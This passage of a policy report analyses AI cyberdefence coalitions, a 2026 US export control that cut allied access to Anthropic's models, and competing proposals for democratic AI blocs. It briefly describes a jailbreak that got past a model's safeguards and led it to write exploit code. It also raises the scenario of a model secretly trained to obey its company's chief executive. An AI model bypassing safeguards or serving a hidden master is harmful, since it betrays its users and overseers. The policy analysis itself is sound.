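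The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in building Claude further into its systems. The second ruling did not overturn the first because the cases concerned different legal bases.

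During this dispute, other officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported a White House meeting with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17, as the administration sought wider access to Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation.

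At about the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to roughly 70 more companies, for a total of about 120 (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). About a month later, after further work with the government, Anthropic announced an expansion twice as large as the one officials had opposed.

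The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American government networks, was among the early users of Mythos Preview. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on June 24, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer model. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so it would presumably be among the first members of any American-led defensive coalition, but its own government had limited its access.

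These disputes make it hard to treat "the United States" as a single actor with a known amount of friendly compute. An American AI company, its military customer and the White House disagreed about who should have the model and for what purposes, though none of them was on the attackers' side. A coalition could face similar disagreements in an emergency, with much less time to settle them in court.

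### Could the leading company become too powerful?

If the companies cooperate, they might come to depend on whichever has the best model. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, described this danger in 2026. It compares AI defence to policing, where the police need cars once criminals have them. If AI finds software flaws, commits subtle fraud or guides drones faster than people can respond, people will need other AI systems to protect them.

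The leading developers are now only a few months apart, so a customer unhappy with one can switch to another. The danger comes if AI begins to speed up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead and its AI makes research ten times faster. In those three months it would make two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Its competitors may get the same acceleration when they reach that point, but by then the leader's model could be far beyond theirs.

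The police and the military might then have only one system good enough to protect them. In the blog's example that system is Claude, so people would have to rely on Claude even when Claude was the threat. If the developer had secretly trained the system to obey its chief executive, the government would be relying on something like foreign double agents. The company could also keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the military.

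The best reply is that a large lead may never appear, and that if one does, others could restrain the leader. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that various companies have already released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber capabilities. The cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic and OpenAI could cut them off, and in June the US government showed that it could take a model out of use.

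This reply is convincing for the AI industry of 2026, but it is weaker in the situation the blog warns about, where a fast acceleration could make competitors' models and downloadable ones obsolete within months. Chip owners and officials would also have to notice the danger in time, possibly with security systems that already ran on the leader's model. Chip owners that depend on the leader for security may hesitate to stop renting chips to it.

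Keeping several developers evenly matched would reduce the danger, as the blog notes, but a close race also leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. Comparing them is also hard. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 76.3% for that model on a hacking test and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two developers' scores come from different tasks. Planned Obsolescence calls for a third party to verify that companies follow whatever limits they accept. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, though that would not by itself give outsiders access to what a company keeps in-house.

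### Who chooses the defenders?

Cooperation so far has been voluntary and substantially commercial. The companies that joined Glasswing or Daybreak had their own software to protect, Anthropic paid for the first use, and the developers gain customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get the model, and points out that restricted access lets developers make money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly. The cooperation should last while it is profitable, but this doesn't guarantee that a hyperscaler would take chips away from its customers during an attack on somebody else.

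The government has mostly influenced who may take part. It opposed one expansion, was consulted on the next and limited access within its own agencies. It has also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share information about AI cyber threats. But it did not direct any company to use its chips for defence in any of these cases.

Anthropic chose the Glasswing members itself, based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that a major attack on most of the members it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Since October, security teams have been able to apply under published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. The lowest covers ordinary defensive work and is open to applications from individuals with identity documents. The middle level is for organisations that test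 systems by attacking them with permission. The highest is for organisations that test critical systems this way, such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government review every application for it together. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest level.

On paper, these criteria assess usefulness and trustworthiness, not political alignment. But according to the launch announcement, the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and all 12 launch partners are American. A company that wanted to protect the most widely used software might have picked much the same partners, since American firms make so much of it. Anthropic and the US government now review applications together, and their decisions will be a better test of whether politics affects membership, especially when a qualified applicant comes from a country the government distrusts.

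## Can allied states count on access to American models?

On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that immediately required it to have a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered people in allied countries, foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

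The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and by November NATO was using American models widely. But allied countries own so few AI chips that they would join an American-led defence mainly as users of American models. If Washington can take those models away in an evening, the coalition at least partly meets the fourth mark of a bloc, a leading state that can cut off the other members.

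### Eighteen days in June

The models, the public Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, were three days old when the letter came. The same day, Anthropic apologised to customers and told them that its older models would keep working (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

Some customers may have depended on the new models without knowing it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies, warns that internal tools and autonomous agents can pass requests to a restricted model in the background. For example, a Dutch bank might have bought a code-checking tool from a vendor that had just moved it to Fable 5. The bank would have lost the tool or gone back to a weaker model, even though it had never dealt with Anthropic.

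American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use it, Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. These partners were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The exemption extended to their foreign employees, so French engineers could use Mythos 5 if they worked for one of the chosen American companies, but not if they worked for France's own cyber agency.

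Four days later, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic announced the return of both models on July 1.

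### Was there a good security reason?

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and their report reached the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models.

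Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the publicly downloadable Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

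Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake, but many independent specialists took its side. In an open letter, a group led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos asked Lutnick to lift the order. The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. The signers described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". They argued that the jailbreak only allowed people to check code for security problems, which defenders do every day, and that Chinese downloadable models were only months behind. Katie Moussouris, who had given technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, told CyberScoop that restricting all foreign sales of Fable 5 was "heavy handed" and "misguided".

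Some critics of the order also objected to the letter. The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer opposed the controls but complained that some signers had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing members.

Even if this particular jailbreak was minor, the government has a case for a pause. Officials who learn that someone has got past one safeguard may reasonably worry about the others, and a short pause while engineers investigate is a small burden if the model can break into power grids. But that is an argument for pausing the model for everyone. The jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American criminal as for a Russian spy, and it was no more dangerous in the hands of an allied user such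 as a Danish hospital. The order restricted access by nationality because export law does. Commerce used the power it had, and the rule didn't distinguish allied users from adversaries.

### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

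The letter to Anthropic rested on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows Commerce to require a licence for products at unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce applied the licence requirement to every foreign person in the world, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that.

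Commerce also took two new steps. It treated the AI model itself as a controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration dropped, had covered only model weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power needs to run a copy. Commerce also treated remote use as an export, although the weights never left Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of software used over the internet. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

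American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, that counts as an export to Canada. But the transfer counts only if the company "releases" the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's question probably doesn't release it. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets a reply, and never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

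Commerce's best answer is that enough access to a model might amount to taking the technology, because someone could distill it by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, yet the export rules don't count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a release. It's hard to see why the chance of distilling a model should be treated differently.

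Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more willing to accept that the government had some authority. He suggested that particular outputs, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. That theory would justify blocking those outputs, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop them, which was the point in dispute.

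Such legal doubts are little help to an ally that needs access quickly. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, when the models had been off for 11 days. Congress could also remove the doubts by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January and would give the Commerce Department express power over the remote use of controlled technology.

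Enforcement was not much of an obstacle either. Nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of the software to go on using, so one letter to the company was enough. The R Street Institute, a think tank that called the affair a fiasco, argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can track. That is a good objection to controls on software that people can copy, but it doesn't apply here.

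### What happened to the allies

Britain had the best access from the start. Its AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview, and it helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, alongside the US government, in the weeks before the model's release on June 9. Britain still lost the use of Fable 5 three days after the release, because the order made no exception for it. Helping to test a model's safety therefore does not guarantee an ally continued access to it.

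EU institutions openly demanded access to Mythos in the spring, when only a few countries were allowed to evaluate it, according to ChinaTechNews' *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), which cites Politico. OpenAI was less restrictive. In May it announced cybersecurity partnerships with large European firms, according to Miller's *OpenAI expands cyber push with enterprise security partnerships in Europe* (2026). Some European organisations gained access to Mythos when Anthropic expanded Glasswing on June 2, ten days before the export control.

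Switching to OpenAI would have only partly solved the problem. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of trusted partners, which Politico described as approved US firms. For several days, most allied organisations could not use the newest model of either company. They still had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were good enough to find every flaw in Amazon's report, so the immediate loss was probably small. The loss would matter more if a new model were far ahead of the previous one, or if attackers already had something as good.

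NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after the controls ended. Before the meeting, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and she expected them to talk on the sidelines instead. Jeanne Shaheen, a US senator, planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. Meanwhile, a State Department spokesperson was insisting that every ally must adopt trusted, leading-edge AI, which must have been hard advice to follow for allies that had just lost access to such a model overnight.

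### Europe's dependence

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to build its own AI. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that the United States increasingly treats advanced AI as an asset for military and cyber operations, including attacks, while the EU relies on regulation, legal restraint and recovery after an incident. They conclude that Europe depends on technology from a system whose strategic logic it "does not share and cannot control".

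Besides a cutoff, Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that a model might stay available while the US government changes what it will do. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which OpenAI won a military contract within hours of the ban on its rival. They conclude that European organisations can't treat an American developer's safeguards as permanent, because the US government may press the developer to loosen them. A hospital in Spain, for example, could find that its supplier had relaxed a safeguard to satisfy a US government customer.

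They also worry that Europe relies on American intelligence warnings about attacks as well as on American models and cloud services, so a political quarrel could cut off all three at once. They recommend "asymmetric resilience" rather than trying to match American or Chinese offensive power. This means spending heavily on defensive AI, spare systems and quick recovery, so that an attacker gains less from an attack. They add that the EU's draft Cloud and AI Development Act, presented in June, will take years to come into effect.

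Csernatoni and Pawlak published on July 6 but wrote while the export control was still in force. The control's quick end is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of their argument. American officials had good reasons to settle because, as Rozenshtein noted at the time, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had its own reasons to compromise. Foreign customers benefited from both pressures without having to act.

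But the reversal is mainly evidence about how long a cutoff is likely to last, and it doesn't give Europeans any control. Washington and Anthropic negotiated the terms between themselves, and the conditions Lutnick described protect American interests in future models but include no promises to foreign users. Csernatoni and Pawlak seem right about this lack of control, and events after June 30 have not proved them wrong.

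### What allies have now

Access had widened a good deal by the autumn. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on November 17, announced that NATO's core institutions were using the company's cybersecurity models through the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. The institutions had used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

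That would be enough for 3,000 attempts a month on AISI's simulated network, at the 100 million tokens AISI allowed Mythos Preview for each attempt. The token figure is a peak, though, and OpenAI didn't specify the period it covers, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) noted. It also includes everything the models read, and an agent working through a large program may read the same files many times. The figure is therefore good evidence that NATO uses the models seriously, but little evidence of how much safer its networks are.

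Results from the EU and Poland are more informative. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reports that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, all of which now have fixes. ENISA and the EU institutions' emergency response team also examined 27 software projects with models from several developers. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's response team found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment and checked that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. National agencies in France and Germany also have access, as does Ukraine, which is not in NATO and uses the models to protect civilian infrastructure.

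These arrangements are much broader than what allies had in April, when most European governments were still asking for a first look at Mythos. NATO's cyberdefense spending has also grown. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) reported in December that NATO was using AI to search for weaknesses in its own systems.

NATO also wants to be able to choose between suppliers. Dylan Browne, who manages the NATO agency, expects the data on token use to help it "evaluate competing solutions" and make better purchases. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic protects NATO against a price rise or a failure at one company, but not against a government that can issue orders to both. For that, NATO would need a model whose weights it could keep on its own machines, or a supplier outside American jurisdiction. One candidate is the French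 developer Mistral, which has formed a defence alliance with the German company Helsing. Kimi K2.7 would also work technically, since the American government cannot switch off a copy that somebody has already downloaded, but few NATO governments would want to defend their networks with a Chinese model. The best American models also remain ahead of both alternatives.

### How much can one cutoff prove?

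Events in June showed that the US government can deny allies an American model within hours, without consulting them, as long as the developer runs it on servers that Washington can reach. A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI would not help, because an American company has to obey its government's order whatever it has promised a customer. In this respect, a coalition built on American models does have a leading state that can cut off its members.

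The government's use of this power looks less like the behaviour of a bloc. In June it distinguished between the United States and all other countries, grouping Britain with China, and its first exceptions were for American organisations. The order did not reward countries for being allies or push them to take a position against Beijing.

This single case is a poor basis for predicting how Washington would behave in a crisis, and it was unusual. The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth welcomed the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. No ally was under a major attack that depended on Fable 5, so we don't know whether Washington would have made an exception for one. The government could in future use access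 to win concessions from an ally in another dispute, but it did not do so in June, so the episode is not evidence that it would.

The later growth in access is also weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. It shows American officials are willing to let allies use these models heavily in ordinary times. Allies may have accepted the offer because they trust Washington, or because they have nothing better. Heavier use would make another cutoff more damaging to both sides. NATO would lose more, and the United States would disrupt an alliance whose networks its own forces use.

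A second cutoff might last longer than the first. In June Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so American companies lost the models too and had good reason to complain. Developers now check the identity of many customers who want their most capable cyber models. If those checks let them sort users by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and there would be much less domestic pressure to end it. Commerce could reassure allies by giving their cyber agencies a standing licence before the next dispute, much as it exempted American organisations on June 26. Those agencies would then start out exempt from a new order, though Commerce could still revoke the licence.

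## Have the coalition's advocates proposed a bloc?

Some advocates have proposed a bloc. In October 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would get ahead in AI, keep chips from its adversaries and reward countries that supported it. Other proposals are more open, and Amodei's own plan has since changed. The proposals are hard to judge because most aim both to protect people from rogue AI and criminals and to stay ahead of China.

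### An entente of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use their lead to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to any country that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the same bargain.

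The argument for this coalition is about autocracies, not rogue AI or criminals. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and he feared that better surveillance and propaganda would help dictators. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrived, meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to run as millions of copies.

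The 2024 plan has three of the four marks of a bloc. Members qualify by their form of government, their rivals are states, and outsiders go without chips and perhaps much else. Amodei didn't name a leading state, explain how members would make decisions, or specify which benefits would depend on a country's political support. Earlier in the same essay, he hoped that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. If access to new medicines depended on political support, patients in a neutral country might wait longer.

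### How Amodei's plan changed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei sorted the dangers of AI into five groups, including AI that acts on its own aims, destruction by terrorists, and the use of AI to seize power. He proposed the coalition as a defence against the seizure of power. He listed the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors to worry about, but he listed democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and of AI companies such as his own.

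His reason for wanting a lead resembles the compute-majority argument. He wrote that people can counter drones with drones and cyberattacks with cyberdefence, but only if their AI is as capable and as plentiful as the attacker's. He considered an even balance insufficient, because each rival could still use AI to repress its own people. Whoever was slightly ahead might also pull further ahead, since each generation of AI helps to build the next.

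The January essay is harsher towards rivals and stricter with members than the first one. Amodei called for an end to all sales of chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He also wanted democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside, which goes well beyond defence. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democracies against their own citizens, and suggested treating some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity.

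The fullest version came in June. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that members should:

- share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and track terrorists and other misusers together;
- spread AI's economic benefits, for example by aligning the way they approve new drugs;
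- defend one another with AI, including cyberdefences, drones, classified compute and shared intelligence;
- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home;
- help one another through AI-related job losses.

This essay is the first of the three to also give the coalition the job of dealing with rogue AI and criminals, and it is more explicit about how countries can join. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit states that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join, and each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs.

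So political alignment would decide who joined first, and conduct would matter more later. But the conduct is partly political, because to qualify, the Chinese government would have to give up surveillance methods that Amodei thinks it already uses on its own people. It could fairly regard that as a demand to change how it governs, although the same rule would bind the United States.

The promise of sovereignty also doesn't settle whether a leading state could cut members off. Amodei wanted members to share hardware, but he proposed no rule to stop the United States from withholding a model. That same month, the Commerce Department's order cut off every ally's access to his company's newest models.

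### Three circles of cooperation

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues proposed different memberships for different tasks. Their colleagues included Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND. Cuéllar and Matheny later commented on drafts of Amodei's June essay, so the two proposals are not wholly independent.

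They warn about what the worst people and governments might do with the most advanced models, and about loss of control over a very capable model. To prepare for either threat, they argue, governments must build and test models designed to do terrible harm, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens. This work would be secret and hazardous, and they say only a small group of countries should do it.

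That group would grow out of the cooperation between the British and American AI safety institutes. Zelikow and colleagues did not want to admit even Canada, Australia and New Zealand automatically, though all three already share intelligence with Britain and the United States. They wanted a coalition of the "ready, willing, and able", so an ally would also need something to contribute.

A wider circle would bring together the countries that supply AI hardware, which outside China are mainly the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. They might share the benefits of safe AI with states that accept safeguards on their own AI work, and enforce the bargain with export controls. The paper takes no position on that idea, but it supports including China in a broader suppliers' group if China sets up a safety institute. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a precedent,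 since its members include both countries that plan nuclear defence together and countries outside their alliance. The widest circle would be for scientific exchange, such as the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which China has already taken part.

The inner circle has several features of a bloc. It consists of allies, the United States leads it, and its stated purpose includes "securing democratic advantage". But it mainly withholds knowledge of how to make AI do harm, while safety guidance and standards are supposed to reach everyone. Keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading seems a much better reason to exclude a country than wanting it to fall behind. Still, protection and dangerous knowledge are often hard to separate. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so the inner circle would often have a reason to keep a discovery to itself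 for a while.

### An inspectorate, a chip agreement and a joint project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared several ways for governments to control the most advanced AI. The comparison shows that power over chips can support institutions with quite different policies toward outsiders.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, started with national rules for the largest training runs and added three international institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check whether countries followed them and help spread AI's benefits. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A Secure Chips Agreement would restrict exports of large quantities of the best chips to countries that met the agency's standards. It borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT),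 which makes trade in nuclear material depend on IAEA safeguards. Through the third institution, the United States, its allies and their leading companies would train the most advanced models together.

Under the chip agreement, access would depend on a country's conduct, so a state that failed to meet the standards could improve its practices and then buy chips. Belfield noted that this would give China a way to regain access, which the existing export controls did not. In principle, the suppliers could use their control of chips to enforce safety rules on friends and rivals alike. But Belfield thought the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of spying. If the agency stayed that way, there would be little practical difference between selecting countries for their conduct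 and selecting them for their political alignment.

The joint project would be a bloc by all four marks. Its members would be liberal democracies, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and some EU countries. Belfield called a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". The United States would host and guard the data centres. Belfield considered giving members votes but expected Washington to make the decisions and only inform or consult the others. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get limited access while the United States gets the most.

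Allies would have some bargaining power, because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. In theory they could withhold these and build their own project. Belfield doubted they would, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for protection against China.

Belfield also ranked the allied project against one run by companies and one run by a single government. The allied project came first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resisting misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgement, and one of them looks doubtful for defence against rogue AI. In its later stages the partnership could absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to it. That would leave fewer places where a dangerous model could appear,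 but it would create the dependence on a single developer that Planned Obsolescence warns about.

### Which measures serve which aim?

One way to separate the two aims is to imagine that China joined in. Safety tests would work better if Chinese developers took them too, whereas a ban on selling chips to China would lose its point. The main measures in these proposals divide roughly as follows:

| Measure | Proposed by | Helps against rogue AI and criminals? | Helps against China? |
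|---|---|---|---|
| Common safety tests | Amodei; Belfield | Yes | Hardly |
| Joint tracking of terrorists who misuse AI | Amodei | Yes | No |
| AI-led cyberdefence | Amodei | Yes | Yes |
| Secret study of dangerous models | Zelikow and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Denying chips to China | Amodei | Only indirectly | Yes |
| AI-powered drones and military superiority | Amodei | Hardly | Yes |
| Disrupting autocracies from the inside | Amodei | No | Yes |

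The measures that help only against China most clearly require a bloc. Any government willing to help can take part in tests and the hunt for terrorists, and in cyberdefence as long as it is not the attacker.

Denying chips is the hardest measure to classify. Belfield worried about "compute havens", countries that would attract developers by having no safety rules. Keeping chips out of such places would make it harder to train a dangerous model there. But that is a reason to refuse chips to any country with poor safeguards, and it would not justify refusing them to a Chinese laboratory with good ones. The ban also leaves Chinese banks and ministries with less computing power to fight an escaped AI. The loss to the defence is probably small, since Chinese companies own so little of the world's compute, but the damage to trust could matter more.

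### Pax Silica is about supply chains

The nearest existing grouping is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes it as an effort to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, on access to AI and its wider use, lists 35 countries.

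Pax Silica's members cooperate on mines, factories and investment, which could make it easier to build AI for any purpose, including defence. But it is not a cyberdefence pact. Its declaration is not legally binding, and signing it doesn't oblige a country to share software patches, reserve chips for defence or help another signatory under attack.

The founders included four of the six hardware suppliers that Zelikow and colleagues listed, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. AI chips depend on Taiwanese packaging and on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the original group, though important, could not have supplied itself.

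Pax Silica also isn't a coalition of democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, the same month Amodei warned that undemocratic governments might seize the large data centres on their territory. The Gulf states offer money, energy and room to build, and they have good relations with Washington. Their inclusion suggests that the United States was choosing partners because they were useful and friendly rather than because of their form of government. That would still count as political alignment, but a more flexible kind than Amodei had in mind.

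As for the other marks, China is the obvious rival, since it refines most of the world's rare earths and the initiative aims to reduce dependence on vulnerable supplies. The United States leads, but the declaration gives it no power to command anyone. Pax Silica might grow into a bloc with obligations of its own. So far, individual governments' export controls do much more to exclude China than anything Pax Silica's members have signed together.

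### Would the coalition start a race nobody can win?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who studies AI safety, objects to the entente for a reason that would hold even if every member were admirable. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) pointed to the words "scaling quickly" in Amodei's plan. He argued that if the West races to build AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He expected such AI to arrive before anyone knew how to control it. He called this a "suicide race" because both sides would lose control to the machines, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

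Tegmark wanted governments to encourage AI that people can control and to hold back the rest until its makers could give numerical safety guarantees, as the makers of jet engines must. He expected the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, and then to coordinate them. He also wrote of the two "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into following. His alternative would remove the rivalry between blocs, but smaller states would still have to follow rules the great powers had made.

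The advocates' best reply is that a large lead makes it safer to slow down. Belfield argued that an allied project well ahead of its rivals would face less pressure to race and could spend longer on testing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), published on the economist Noah Smith's blog, likewise supports extending the American lead to gain leverage in negotiations and time to manage risks. Chip controls could in theory produce such a lead by slowing China without speeding up American companies.

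That reply works only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. American developers also race one another, and a ban on chip sales to China doesn't change that. In June, Amodei partly addressed this by calling for mandatory tests of powerful models and for government power to block their release. But he wanted to regulate models much as governments regulate aircraft and save stricter measures for later, whereas Tegmark would stop uncontrollable systems during development. If Tegmark is right about how hard control is, a few extra years may not be enough.

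A commenter on Tegmark's post identified the main disagreement as whether people are more likely to lose control of AI or to end up under a permanent dictatorship. The commenter guessed that Amodei would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that the coalition halved a 60% risk of permanent dictatorship but raised the risk of losing control from 15% to 25%. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would accept the trade, but someone who thought extinction far worse, or who agreed with Tegmark that a race would very probably end in loss of control, would refuse it.

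Tegmark's objection is much stronger against the race to build new models than against using existing models to find and repair software flaws. The coalition could do this repair work without scaling faster than anyone else.

### The alliances of 1914

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei's January essay, objects to the word "entente", which recalls the Triple Entente that Britain, France and Russia formed before the First World War. It argues that when two armed alliances face each other, a small local conflict can draw in every member on both sides. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms for defence, its neighbour sees a threat and arms as well, and both end up less safe.

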